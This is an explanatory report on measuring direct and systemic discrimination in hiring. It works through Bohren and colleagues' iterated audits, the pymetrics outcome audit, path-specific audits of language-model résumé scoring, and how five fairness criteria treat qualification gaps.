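In a 2025 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Bohren and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of a gap in one decision comes from discrimination in an earlier one. In one of their experiments, on entry-level hiring at automotive firms, discrimination in the first round of hiring left Black applicants with less experience, which accounted for about half of the discrimination they faced in the second round.

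### A system of linked decisions

Bohren and colleagues treat hiring as one decision in a *system*, a network in which each decision can change a person's abilities or what the next decision maker sees. A researcher picks one decision to study, such as hiring for a particular job, and chooses which other decisions to include.

Bohren and colleagues call the characteristics people have when they enter the chosen set of decisions a "reference qualification". The term can cover a résumé or school record as well as the ability to do the job, so "starting point" is a less confusing name.

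The definitions build on the earlier formula for the difference between two groups' selection rates. Let r_A(c) and r_B(c) again be the rates at which an employer advances applicants from groups A and B with credentials c. Let p_A(c | y) and p_B(c | y) be the proportions of each group's members with starting point y who have credentials c by the time they apply. Then

direct discrimination at credentials c = r_A(c) − r_B(c)

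total discrimination at starting point y = Σ p_A(c | y) × r_A(c) − Σ p_B(c | y) × r_B(c)

systemic discrimination at starting point y = Σ [p_A(c | y) − p_B(c | y)] × r_A(c)

Direct discrimination is the gap in how an employer treats applicants from groups A and B who have the same credentials, while total discrimination is the gap between applicants who started alike, whatever credentials they have acquired since. Systemic discrimination is the gap that would remain between applicants who started alike if the employer treated everyone as it treats group A. Total discrimination is the sum of this remaining gap and the average direct discrimination that group B's applicants face.

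The second sum here covers only the differences in credentials that arise after people enter the system, whereas in the earlier formula it covered the whole difference between the groups. If group B already had fewer credentials when they entered, the resulting gap counts as neither direct nor systemic discrimination.

A researcher can also calculate systemic discrimination with r_B in place of r_A, which gives the gap that would remain if the employer treated everyone as it treats group B. The two results differ when a credential helps one group more than the other, and Bohren and colleagues sometimes average them.

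### Where the system begins

The choice of starting point can reverse the result. Bohren and colleagues imagine a clinic where a nurse records each patient's family history and a doctor uses the file to decide whether to recommend a cancer test. An economist gives doctors identical files and finds that they recommend the test slightly less often for White patients than for Black patients. A second economist has patients tell nurses identical histories and finds that White patients get the test slightly more often, because nurses describe White patients' histories in more serious terms and doctors only partly correct for this. If researchers instead compare patients with the same cancer status, White patients have a large advantage, because Black patients less often know which diseases their relatives had.

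All these findings can be true at once. In *Griggs*, similarly, Duke Power treated Black and White employees with the same diploma status alike, so a study that compares employees with the same diploma status finds no discrimination. A study that compares employees equally able to do the job finds systemic discrimination, because the Black employees were less likely than the White employees to have a diploma.

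If the researcher includes only the hiring decision, total discrimination equals direct discrimination. If the researcher includes every decision that affected the applicants and assumes the groups were identical before any of those decisions, total discrimination equals the raw gap in selection rates. Most useful studies lie between these extremes.

Some cases remain disputed. If women more often choose jobs with flexible hours because of how they were raised, a researcher can count the effects of that choice as discrimination or leave them out. Expected discrimination raises a similar question. In a laboratory experiment from a 2023 draft, Bohren and colleagues had two companies pay participants according to a noisy measure of their effort, and one company underpaid members of one group. Participants who expected this put in less effort, so they also earned less from the other company,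 which applied the same rule to everyone.

*What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024) defines systemic discrimination as the amplification of an existing injustice and deliberately leaves readers to decide what is unjust. Applying this definition also requires a baseline that the data can't supply.

### How an iterated audit works

An *iterated audit* runs a matched-résumé audit at each stage and also measures how the result of one decision affects the next. Adding up the gaps from each stage would not be enough to measure total discrimination. A small amount of discrimination in awarding internships could matter a great deal if later employers hire almost nobody without one. Or later employers might know that one group had fewer chances and put less weight on internships for its members, which would cancel the earlier discrimination.

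Its constructive version suits simple credentials, such as whether someone has had a job. The steps are as follows.

1. Audit the earlier decision with matched résumés.
2. Audit the later decision with matched résumés, some with the credential that the earlier decision provides and some without it.
3. Use the results of the first audit to estimate what proportion of each group would have obtained the credential.
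4. Combine those proportions with the success rates from the second audit, using the formulas above.

This becomes impractical when the earlier decision produces something complicated, such as a letter, because the researcher can't test every possible letter. In the experimental version, the researcher instead swaps whole letters, as in the experiment with men's and women's recommendation letters described earlier. Changing only the name measures direct discrimination, changing only the letter measures systemic discrimination, and changing both measures the total. This shows how much the letters matter, but not which of their features do.

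### Two rounds of hiring at automotive firms

Bohren and colleagues used the constructive version to study hiring for entry-level sales jobs at AutoZone, O'Reilly, Advance Auto, AutoNation and Napa. They sent about 1,000 applications, usually four to each opening. The applicants had distinctively White or Black names, and either no work experience or one earlier job at a similar local business. All had finished high school and taken an automotive workshop in high school. The October 2024 draft reports these callback rates.

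| Applicant | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

After adjusting for differences between cities, the gap in callback rates among beginners was 13.3 points. Across both races, one earlier job raised the callback rate by about 10 points, or by half, but the increase was about 14 points for Black applicants and only 5 for White applicants. Experience therefore removed most of the penalty for a Black name, but Black applicants found it much harder to get that experience. An audit that used only experienced applicants would have found the 4-point gap and missed the larger one among beginners.

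Not every callback leads to a job, so the researchers surveyed 107 hiring managers in the industry about how often an interview results in an offer. The managers estimated the rate at 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it, and reported only a small, statistically insignificant difference by race.

The researchers also counted the entry-level openings at these firms in each municipality. The median municipality had eight, a quarter had five or fewer, and a quarter had 18 or more. With eight openings, total discrimination in the second round was nearly twice direct discrimination.

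### Combining the two rounds

For a simplified calculation with the same figures, suppose that every beginner applies for eight jobs and each employer decides independently.

1. One application from a White beginner leads to an offer 25.6% × 55% = 14.1% of the time. For a Black beginner, the figure is 13.2% × 55% = 7.3%.
2. The chance of at least one offer from eight applications is 1 − (1 − 0.141)⁸, or 70%, for a White beginner. The same formula gives 45% for a Black beginner.
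3. In the second round, one application from someone with experience leads to an offer 31% × 71% = 22.0% of the time for White applicants and 27% × 71% = 19.2% for Black applicants. People who found no job in the first round have the same chances as before.
4. Averaging over people with and without experience, White applicants get an offer 19.7% of the time and Black applicants 12.7%. Total discrimination is 7 points.
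5. If employers treated everyone as they treat Black applicants, White applicants' greater experience would still give them an advantage of 3 points. This is systemic discrimination, and the other 4 points are direct.

By this calculation, 43% of total discrimination is systemic. But if employers treated everyone as they treat White applicants, the remaining gap would be 2 points, or 28% of the total, because experience helps White applicants less. If people apply for eight jobs in the second round as well, and we count who gets at least one offer, the two shares become 46% and 20%. So Bohren and colleagues' figure of about half is near the top of the range that a simplified version gives with these inputs.

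The number of openings, which economists call *market thickness*, makes an even larger difference. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of first-round openings, again assuming that employers treat everyone as they treat Black applicants.

| First-round openings | White applicants who get a first job | Black applicants who get a first job | Total discrimination | Systemic share |
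|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7.1 points | 11% |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 7.0 points | 43% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 98% | 3.1 points | 9% |

Systemic discrimination matters most when the number of openings is intermediate. Few people in either group gain experience when there is one opening, and nearly everyone does when there are fifty, even though employers still turn away Black beginners more often. Bohren and colleagues found the same pattern and suggest that policies against discrimination in first jobs should focus on markets of intermediate size.

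Eight openings may not be eight separate chances, however, if employers use the same software. Bommasani and colleagues found that the vendor pymetrics influenced hiring for many positions at different employers. Fortune (2026) reported from their study that rejection by one company helped predict rejection by the next, and that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were rejected from all of them. In the extreme case, where eight employers always make the same decision about a person, a beginner has no better chance with eight openings than with one.

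### Letters of recommendation

For the letters experiment, Bohren and colleagues used ChatGPT and résumés in engineering and computing. They recruited 296 hiring managers, who each rated four candidates' chances of reaching the next stage and suggested an hourly wage. The managers had reason to answer carefully because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real job seekers. The table gives the advantage for men, or for women with letters written for men, in standard deviations.

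| Comparison | Rating | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total: men with men's letters and women with women's letters | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Systemic: women with men's letters and women with women's letters | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Direct: men and women with the same letters | 0.02 | −0.11 |

The total wage gap is the 21% mentioned earlier. Letters account for 93% of the gap in ratings and more than all of the gap in wages, since managers offered women slightly more than men when both had the same letters. Among men and women with the same letters, neither the difference in ratings nor the difference in wages was statistically significant.

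The researchers also tried a simpler method. They scored each letter for language about ability, leadership, independence and being outstanding, and included those scores in a regression. Almost the whole gap between men and women remained. An analyst relying on that regression could have concluded that the letters made no difference, even though changing the letters had produced the gap.

The way the researchers generated the letters limits what the experiment can show about real referees. ChatGPT first wrote one letter for each of four candidates, two men and two women. After checking that the men's letters were more formal, positive and assertive, the researchers asked for more letters with similar sentiment and wording, until each candidate had 25. If one of the four original letters was unusually good or bad by chance, the letters based on it would have been too. The experiment shows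 that such differences between letters can cause a large gap, but the gap may be a different size for letters written by people or by newer models.

### Do employers correct for earlier discrimination?

Hiring managers can know that Black applicants had fewer chances to gain experience and still rate them lower for having less of it. In an iterated audit from the 2023 draft, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers about a 2003 study by the sociologist Devah Pager, in which Black applicants had less success getting entry-level jobs than equally qualified White ones. The managers then rated résumés whose work histories reflected that difference. They rated Black applicants about 0.2 standard deviations lower overall, almost entirely because of the difference in experience.

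A laboratory experiment in the same draft made it easier for evaluators to correct for the bias. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, told evaluators exactly how the performance signals favoured one group, and paid them for accurate predictions. The first evaluators, who saw the signals, corrected for only part of the bias. Evaluators who saw the first evaluators' assessments made no significant correction.

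Earlier discrimination sometimes removes the evidence a manager would need to correct for it. In an online experiment, Bohren and colleagues had recruiters choose workers, and 501 hiring managers saw a worker's test score only if a recruiter had chosen that person. Recruiters chose 64% of men and 36% of women, although men and women did equally well. Among workers with high scores, managers hired men 24 percentage points more often than women, with 15 points due to direct discrimination and 9 to systemic discrimination. Among those with low scores, the systemic part was −4 points, small enough to be due to chance. Having no score on file hurt high-scoring women and, if anything, helped low-scoring ones, a difference that an average over all women would have hidden.

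### Limits of the hiring estimate

"About half" refers to discrimination within two decisions, among applicants who were otherwise alike, not to the whole hiring gap between Black and White Americans. All the résumés listed a high school education and a similar workshop, so the experiment left out any discrimination before then. Neal and Johnson found large differences in test scores before people started work, and any part of those differences that came from discrimination would add to the systemic total. A third or fourth job could add more. Other parts of the real gap may have nothing to do with discrimination, and the experiment can't estimate those either.

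Bohren and colleagues chose automotive firms because an earlier audit had found the largest racial gap in that industry. Discrimination varies greatly between employers. Kline, Rose and Walters found that the 20% of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. A typical employer probably discriminates less against beginners than these automotive firms do, which would reduce the difference in experience.

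The count of openings covered only the same few firms, but a beginner turned away by AutoZone can apply to a supermarket. Supermarket experience might count for less with an automotive employer, but it would be better than none. If the true number of opportunities is closer to fifty than to eight, systemic discrimination could be a much smaller share of the total.

The survey of managers may bias the result the other way. Managers have reason to say they treat Black and White interviewees alike, and audits that continued to the job offer found substantial discrimination after the callback. If only 45% of callbacks to Black beginners led to offers, instead of 55%, the proportion with a first job in the eight-opening example would fall from 45% to 39%. The survey also covered race and experience in separate questions, so it doesn't show whether managers treat Black beginners differently from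 Black applicants with experience.

The samples were also small. With about 250 applications in each group, a 4-point gap among experienced applicants could easily be due to chance, although an earlier audit of the industry found a similar gap of 6 points. After adjusting for city, the gap was an estimated 8.3 points smaller for experienced applicants than for beginners, with a standard error of 4.4, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that beginners face a large penalty is much stronger than the evidence for the exact split between direct and systemic discrimination.

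### Other settings and hiring software

Estimates of the systemic share vary widely where researchers have applied the framework elsewhere. Bohren and colleagues cite studies that attribute 75% of a racial disparity in home values to systemic discrimination, and two thirds of a pay gap between foreign-born and US-born academics. A study of evictions found that the disparity probably came from direct discrimination. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates that Black workers earn $3,740 less a year in total and $2,230 less through direct discrimination, which makes about 40% of the gap systemic. That study uses a regression instead of an experiment, so any relevant difference it leaves out could be mistaken for discrimination.

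*Discrimination In Multi-Phase Systems*, a study of child protection in Michigan, notes that researchers often lack data linking one phase to the next. Where such data exist, comparing success rates at each phase shows only where disparities occur. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited the whole process at Barcelona's public employment agency, including filtering by software and shortlisting by staff. It found impact ratios of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time ones, even though women made up nearly the same share of registered job seekers (51.5%) as of those hired (49.8%). To learn how much of the disparity in shortlisting came from earlier discrimination, an auditor would also have to know why the candidates' records differed.

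An iterated audit could work well for hiring software, because the auditor can submit as many résumés as needed. If the software ignores names, r_A(c) equals r_B(c) for every set of credentials. Direct discrimination is then zero, and both ways of calculating systemic discrimination give the same answer.

The earlier rule advances 80% of people with a credential and 20% of those without it. If that credential is a first job, then in the market with eight openings, 70% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants would have it. The rule would advance 62% of White applicants and 47% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.76, and the whole 15-point gap would be systemic. The auditor can find the rule's 80% and 20% advancement rates by testing the software, but has to study the employers who filled the first jobs to find the 70% and 45% credential rates.

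## What do audits of real and realistic applicant pools show?

Outcome audits of real applicants include group differences in schooling, habits and work history that matched résumés leave out. The largest independent audit of this kind is the pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues. It covers 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all scored from online games.

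### Pooled results and single positions

The table shows how often pymetrics recommended applicants from each group, first with all positions pooled and then position by position.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with enough data to test | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
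| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

All the pooled ratios are well above four-fifths. An earlier pooled analysis by researchers at pymetrics also found nothing that would call for scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues reproduced that result, then tested each position separately because the federal guidelines apply to each job separately. In 82 positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below four-fifths and the difference was statistically significant.

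*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' summary for the public, explains the contrast with an example. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026) that they found roughly this pattern.

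The published figures suggest that dilution mattered at least as much as cancellation, since very few positions had adverse impact against White applicants. The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 26% of their total. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that 11,513 more of these would have succeeded at the rate of the most selected group. The average shortfall in those positions was 11,513 ÷ 39,986, or 29 percentage points. Averaging over all applications from Black applicants dilutes it to about 7.5 points. Removing the shortfall would raise their pooled rate from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the White rate.

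Pooling by occupation also hides most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 17% of positions showed adverse impact. The occupational average fell below the threshold only in architecture and engineering, to 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures come from ten positions or fewer.

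Pooling positions can also produce a gap that no single position has. If Black applicants applied more often to selective positions, their pooled rate would be lower even if every position treated the groups alike. This happened at Berkeley, where women applied more often to the more competitive departments. The position is therefore the better unit of analysis for testing whether a particular employer's screening disadvantages a group.

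But testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance. Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants, or 17.6%. They argue that this higher figure may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator can investigate one employer without testing all the others.

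For Black applicants, the average ratio across positions was 0.84, compared with 0.90 in the pooled data. Part of that drop occurs because, within each position, each group is compared with whichever group did best there, and that is sometimes due to chance. Even White applicants, who had the highest pooled rate, averaged only 0.96 across positions.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report ratios for each position. New York City's guidance for vendors with data from several employers appears to call for merging all of it. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that their dispute with pymetrics is over whether to merge the data or report by position, not over the company's arithmetic. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

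### Applicants who did not report their race

Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and 3.6% of all applicants reported that they were Black. As a result, only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. The 10.6% is a share of those 772 positions. Lichtenberg describes it as a share of all jobs in the dataset, which the study can't support. Stanford HAI writes that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions that disadvantaged them, but in the study 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%.

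Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total amount of adverse impact, because they could not count applicants who did not report their race or positions with too few reports. That is likely true of the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction. Suppose an algorithm recommends 60% of the White applicants for a position. It also recommends 45% of the 100 Black applicants who report their race and 60% of the 200 who do not. The measured impact ratio is 0.75, but the true one is 0.92. If the Black applicants who did not report their race had instead done worse than those who did, the measured ratio would be too high.

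Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask applicants about race, so the missing answers are concentrated among employers that don't allow the question. Employers that do allow it may be more careful about discrimination than the rest, or they may have been in more trouble over it.

The pool is also international. About 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, 7% gave India, and more than half gave none. The most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is American, and some of these positions may not come under US law. A Black applicant in London and one in Atlanta went through different school systems, so it is hard to tell from a single figure for both how either country's schools or employers shaped the result.

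### Do the gaps reflect qualifications?

Bommasani and colleagues had no information about how good the applicants were or whether the models picked people who did the job well. They note that this does not affect their finding of adverse impact, because unequal selection rates can be enough to start an investigation. But the study cannot show whether a lower recommendation rate reflects a real difference in ability, a useless measure, or both.

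Bana told Smith that the study contains no causal evidence. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures willingness to take risks by having people pop balloons, and Bana repeated a friend's observation that risk aversion looks different in someone at the poverty line than in someone who has never missed a meal.

That example is equally consistent with a qualification gap. If growing up poor makes people cautious, caution may make some of them worse at one job and better at another, and in many jobs it may make no difference. To find out, a researcher would need to compare game scores with later performance separately for each job.

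Pymetrics trained its models to pick out people who played like a client's current employees, which gives some reason for doubt. Bana points out that those workforces were probably not very diverse. If most of a bank's analysts belong to one group, a habit of play common in that group could raise an applicant's score even if it has nothing to do with analysing investments. Earlier discrimination may have influenced who those analysts are.

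The vendor, pymetrics, says it checks models against the four-fifths rule before releasing them and retrains them if necessary, according to *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). One possible reason 82 positions still failed is that an impact ratio depends on who applies as well as on the model, so a model can pass with a test sample and fail with a different set of applicants.

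The study also cannot show whether the software made hiring more or less equal than it would otherwise have been, because Bommasani and colleagues did not compare pymetrics with another way of screening the same people. Stanford HAI nonetheless writes that such tools increase racial bias. Some alternatives would probably have been less equal. Sackett and colleagues put the Black–White difference on cognitive tests at 0.79 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed and 58.3% of White applicants pass, about 28% of Black applicants will pass, an impact ratio of 0.48, compared with a pooled ratio of 0.90 for pymetrics.

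The lack of information about ability also makes it harder to interpret the repeated rejections described earlier. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, more than expected if the decisions were independent. Shared software is a plausible cause, because the vendor reuses game results for up to 330 days and at least 42 models served positions at more than one company. But people who lack some widely useful skill would also be rejected repeatedly, even if the four employers shared no software.

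Bommasani and colleagues checked their method on the fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large US companies, and found no excess of repeated rejections. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kline, Rose and Walters designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for every employer to reject.

Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past screening and see how they fare. Employers who did this would have the missing evidence.

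### Separating the paths

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) estimates how much of a gap in scores comes from education and experience and how much from names and addresses. It can do this because the researchers wrote the résumés and know exactly what each one contains. Unlike the résumés in a matched audit, these reproduce differences between groups in the US population.

Yu and colleagues made 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They took each person's age, sex, race, state and education from a national census survey, and estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey. They drew first names from birth records by year and sex, and surnames from census figures by race. Eight language and image models then scored the résumés from 0 to 100 for suitability.

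To follow the calculation, let S(g, c, n) be the average score of people in group g if they had the education and experience of group c and the names and addresses of group n. Write 0 for women and 1 for men. Then

total effect = S(1, 1, 1) − S(0, 0, 0)

direct effect = S(1, 0, 0) − S(0, 0, 0)

indirect effect = S(1, 1, 1) − S(1, 0, 0)

The total effect is the difference between men and women of the same age and race. The direct effect is the difference that would remain if men had women's credentials, names and addresses. The indirect effect is the change when these characteristics are switched back to men's own. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

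Yu and colleagues then split the indirect effect into two *path-specific effects*, which measure what passes through one set of mediators:

credential path = ½ × {[S(1, 1, 1) − S(1, 0, 1)] + [S(1, 1, 0) − S(1, 0, 0)]}

proxy path = ½ × {[S(1, 1, 1) − S(1, 1, 0)] + [S(1, 0, 1) − S(1, 0, 0)]}

Each path has two terms because the result can depend on the order of the changes. A master's degree may add more to the score under one name than under another, so the researchers change the credentials once with men's names and once with women's, then take the average. This simplifies their definition, which also allows for links between addresses and credentials.

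The table gives four of their results for text résumés, in points out of 100. A positive number means an advantage for men over women, or for White applicants over others. An asterisk marks an effect that could easily be zero.

| Résumés, model and comparison | Total | Direct | Proxy path | Credential path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Llama 3.1 8B, sex | 0.98 | 0.09* | 0.05* | 0.83 |
| Nurses, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, race | 0.20 | −0.08* | 0.26 | 0.02* |
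| Software developers, GPT-4o mini, sex | −0.03* | −0.88 | −0.78 | 1.63 |
| Accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sex | 1.08 | 5.25 | −6.21 | 2.03 |

Education and experience accounted for all of the detectable difference among the teachers, while names and addresses accounted for it among the nurses. GPT-4o mini gave male and female software developers almost the same average score, but only because men's stronger credentials offset a penalty against men of about the same size. An auditor who looked only at average scores would have missed both the credential gap and the penalty.

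Yu and colleagues ran 120 such evaluations, using four models for each combination of five occupations, three résumé formats, and comparison by sex or race. Both paths had clear effects in 53 evaluations. Only the credential path mattered in six, and only the proxy path mattered in six. Direct and indirect effects cancelled out in another six. Of the 80 evaluations in which the résumés had no photo, 49 showed a direct effect.

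Differences in credentials often matter, despite the first of these counts. The full results show a clear effect through education and experience in about two thirds of the evaluations, usually alongside another effect. Four more evaluations had a clear effect through credentials alone, but Yu and colleagues seem to have left them out of the first count because the total indirect effect was too uncertain.

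Most of the effects are small, often under one point out of 100. The results are average scores, not selection rates, so they don't show how many people would lose an interview at a given cut-off.

Including photos sometimes changed the results greatly. When InternVL2, an image model, scored construction labourers, the direct effect in favour of men was 0.14 points without a photo and 7.36 points with one.

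### How far to trust the split

The direct effects are the hardest results to interpret. A text résumé without a photo never states the applicant's sex or race, so the software can infer them only from the name, state, education, jobs and dates. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer group membership from such details and use it. But by their own definitions, an inference from a name belongs on the proxy path, so very little direct effect should remain.

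Part of the effect the researchers call direct may come from how they grouped the data. To get stable estimates, they combined seven levels of education into three, with master's degrees and doctorates in the same group. If more men than women have doctorates and the model scores doctorates higher, the extra points for a doctorate will look like a direct effect of being a man. They also sorted first names into male, female and neutral, which loses information in the same way.

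The calculation also needs scores for men with women's names, and few men have them. For the accountants in the table's last row, the estimated direct effect of 5.25 points and proxy effect of −6.21 may therefore reflect offsetting errors rather than two strong biases. Their sum, a penalty of about one point for men, is more credible. The same sum for software developers, −0.88 plus −0.78, almost exactly offsets 1.63, which is enough to show that the cancellation there was real.

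Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method recovers a known bias. They propose testing this on models deliberately built with a bias.

The résumés also leave out much of what might produce a qualification gap. They represent people aged 18 to 44 who already work in the occupation, so anyone employers kept out is missing. In the earlier example, 50% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B held a credential. Among those the rule advanced, 80% and 63% held it, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17. If a job strictly requires the credential, the gap among employees disappears. This may be why the credential path rarely mattered for nurses, who all need a licence, but nearly always did for accountants.

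These résumés show the level of each applicant's education but little about its quality. Yu and colleagues invented the schools and assigned them without regard to race or sex, so a model that favours graduates of famous universities, or marks down those of historically Black colleges, would show no bias here. Work histories run without gaps from the end of education, so nobody has taken years out to care for a child or look for work. Addresses give only the state, so they cannot reveal discrimination by neighbourhood.

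First names depend on sex and age but not on race, so a Black applicant is no more likely than a White one to have a name like Jamal. Surnames are therefore almost the only signal of race, and the test may miss much of the effect that other audits find with first names. The race comparison also combines all non-White applicants into one group. For software developers, the credential path tended to favour this group over White applicants. Strong credentials in one part of the group could hide weaker ones in another, just as pooling positions hid gaps at pymetrics.

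Yu and colleagues name the two paths "business necessity" and "redlining", and describe the first as legally permissible. Their data do not support that description, because business necessity is a defence that an employer has to prove, and the study did not test whether a model's preference for education or experience predicts better work. According to Sackett and colleagues, years of experience barely predict it. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* would have fallen on the "business necessity" path, but the Supreme Court rejected it. Yu and colleagues say that their classification is not a definitive judgement about fairness, which is a separate question from how large each path is.

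### A vendor's test on real applicants

Four employees of Eightfold, a company that sells recruitment software, tested language models against its own product on roughly 10,000 pairs of real applicants and jobs from 2023 and 2024 (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*). They removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés, had each system score them, and counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that system's median.

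The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957 with Eightfold's product, Match Score, and ranged from 0.640 to 0.809 with nine language models. Match Score was also better at predicting which candidates had succeeded. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, it scored the successful one higher about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models.

Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the language models' results to inherent bias. But no system saw the names, so the gaps could reflect either proxies or qualifications, as with the blinded résumés discussed earlier. The company also pooled all the roles, so the gaps could partly reflect groups applying for different kinds of jobs.

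The lowest ratio can also mislead readers about which groups were disadvantaged. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of White candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. Its headline ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates with Asian candidates. Black candidates were selected at 0.96 times the rate of White candidates. The headline ratio has a margin of error of 0.071, so the true value might be above 0.8.

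Results like these also depend on which cut-off the auditor chooses, and few employers advance everyone above the median. In the audit by Gaebler and colleagues, a different cut-off reversed which groups did better.

On the same masked résumés, Match Score was more accurate than the language models and had smaller racial gaps. Predicting which candidates these employers preferred therefore didn't require the larger gaps. Neither Match Score nor the language models received information about race or sex, so the results don't support Anzenberg and colleagues' further claim that outcomes are fairest when software never considers that information.

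"Success" here means that an employer interviewed the candidate on site, made an offer or hired them. It doesn't measure how well anyone did the job. A system that predicts it accurately may be reproducing past recruiters' preferences, including unfair ones. If those recruiters saw Match Score's ratings before they decided, Match Score would partly be predicting the effect of its own ratings. It also had an advantage over the language models because it was trained on hiring data, while they were given only a prompt.

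Eightfold has an interest in the result and chose the data, the cut-off and the competitors. The numbers could still be right, but an outside team with the same data might have reported them by position and at several cut-offs. Bommasani and colleagues worked under an agreement that let pymetrics ask them to remove confidential information but did not let it veto their findings.

The table compares these designs with the audits described earlier.

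| Design | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-résumé audit | Everything except signs of group membership | Usually the name | Whether the name changes the decision |
| Iterated audit | Applicants' starting point | The name, and a credential that an earlier decision affects | How much of a gap comes from discrimination in that earlier decision |
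| Pooled outcome audit | The vendor or tool | Applicants and positions | Whether groups advance at different rates overall |
| Outcome audit by position | The position | Everything about the applicants | Which positions have unequal rates, but not why |
| Outcome audit with names removed | The absence of names and other obvious signs | Everything else in the application | Whether a gap remains without names, but not whether proxies or qualifications cause it |
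| Path-specific audit of population-based résumés | Age and other group memberships | Education, experience, names and addresses, in roughly realistic proportions | Roughly how much of a gap in scores passes through the listed credentials, but not whether those credentials predict good work |

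## Which fairness criteria count a qualification gap as unfair?

A fairness criterion specifies what must be equal, or which influences must be absent, for a decision to count as fair. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) examines nineteen criteria that depend on causes, and others can be checked from counts alone. A hiring rule can satisfy one criterion and violate another, often because the two treat a qualification gap differently.

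### One rule under five criteria

The rule from the earlier example advances 80% of applicants who hold a credential and 20% of those who don't. Half of group A and 30% of group B hold it. Checking some fairness criteria also requires knowing who could do the job well, so suppose that 80% of credential holders and 30% of other applicants could, regardless of group. Suppose also that the other résumé details the rule uses are unrelated to ability.

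| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants with the credential | 80% of 500 = 400 | 80% of 300 = 240 |
| Able applicants without it | 30% of 500 = 150 | 30% of 700 = 210 |
| All able applicants | 550 | 450 |
| Able holders who advance | 80% of 400 = 320 | 80% of 240 = 192 |
| Able non-holders who advance | 20% of 150 = 30 | 20% of 210 = 42 |
| All able applicants who advance | 350 | 234 |
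| Everyone who advances | 500 | 380 |

These counts are enough to apply five common criteria.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 380 ÷ 1,000 = 38% | Fails, with an impact ratio of 0.76 |
| Parity conditional on credentials | Selection rate with and without the credential | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Passes |
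| Equal opportunity | Selection rate among the able | 350 ÷ 550 = 64% | 234 ÷ 450 = 52% | Fails |
| Equal precision | Share of advanced applicants who are able | 350 ÷ 500 = 70% | 234 ÷ 380 = 62% | Fails |
| Calibration | Share able at each score | 80% and 30% | 80% and 30% | Passes |

*Demographic parity* counts a qualification gap as unfair whenever it leads to unequal selection, regardless of where the gap came from or whether the qualification predicts good work. The four-fifths rule is a looser version of this criterion, as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) point out in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*.

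*Parity conditional on credentials* counts none of the qualification gap as unfair. It assumes that the employer is entitled to use the credential, so the diploma requirement in *Griggs* would have met this criterion.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines *equal opportunity* as equal selection rates among people who would do the job well. Under this criterion, a gap in credentials is unfair if it conceals ability, but a gap in ability itself is not. In the example, 73% of group A's able applicants hold the credential and only 53% of group B's do, so the rule fails the criterion by overlooking a larger share of group B's able applicants. A stricter version, *equalized odds*, also requires equal selection rates among people who would not do the job well. The rule fails this requirement too, since it advances 33% of such applicants in group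 A and 27% in group B.

*Equal precision* works like Becker's outcome test and can mislead in the same way. A smaller share of group B's successful applicants are able, which wrongly suggests that the employer held group B to a lower standard.

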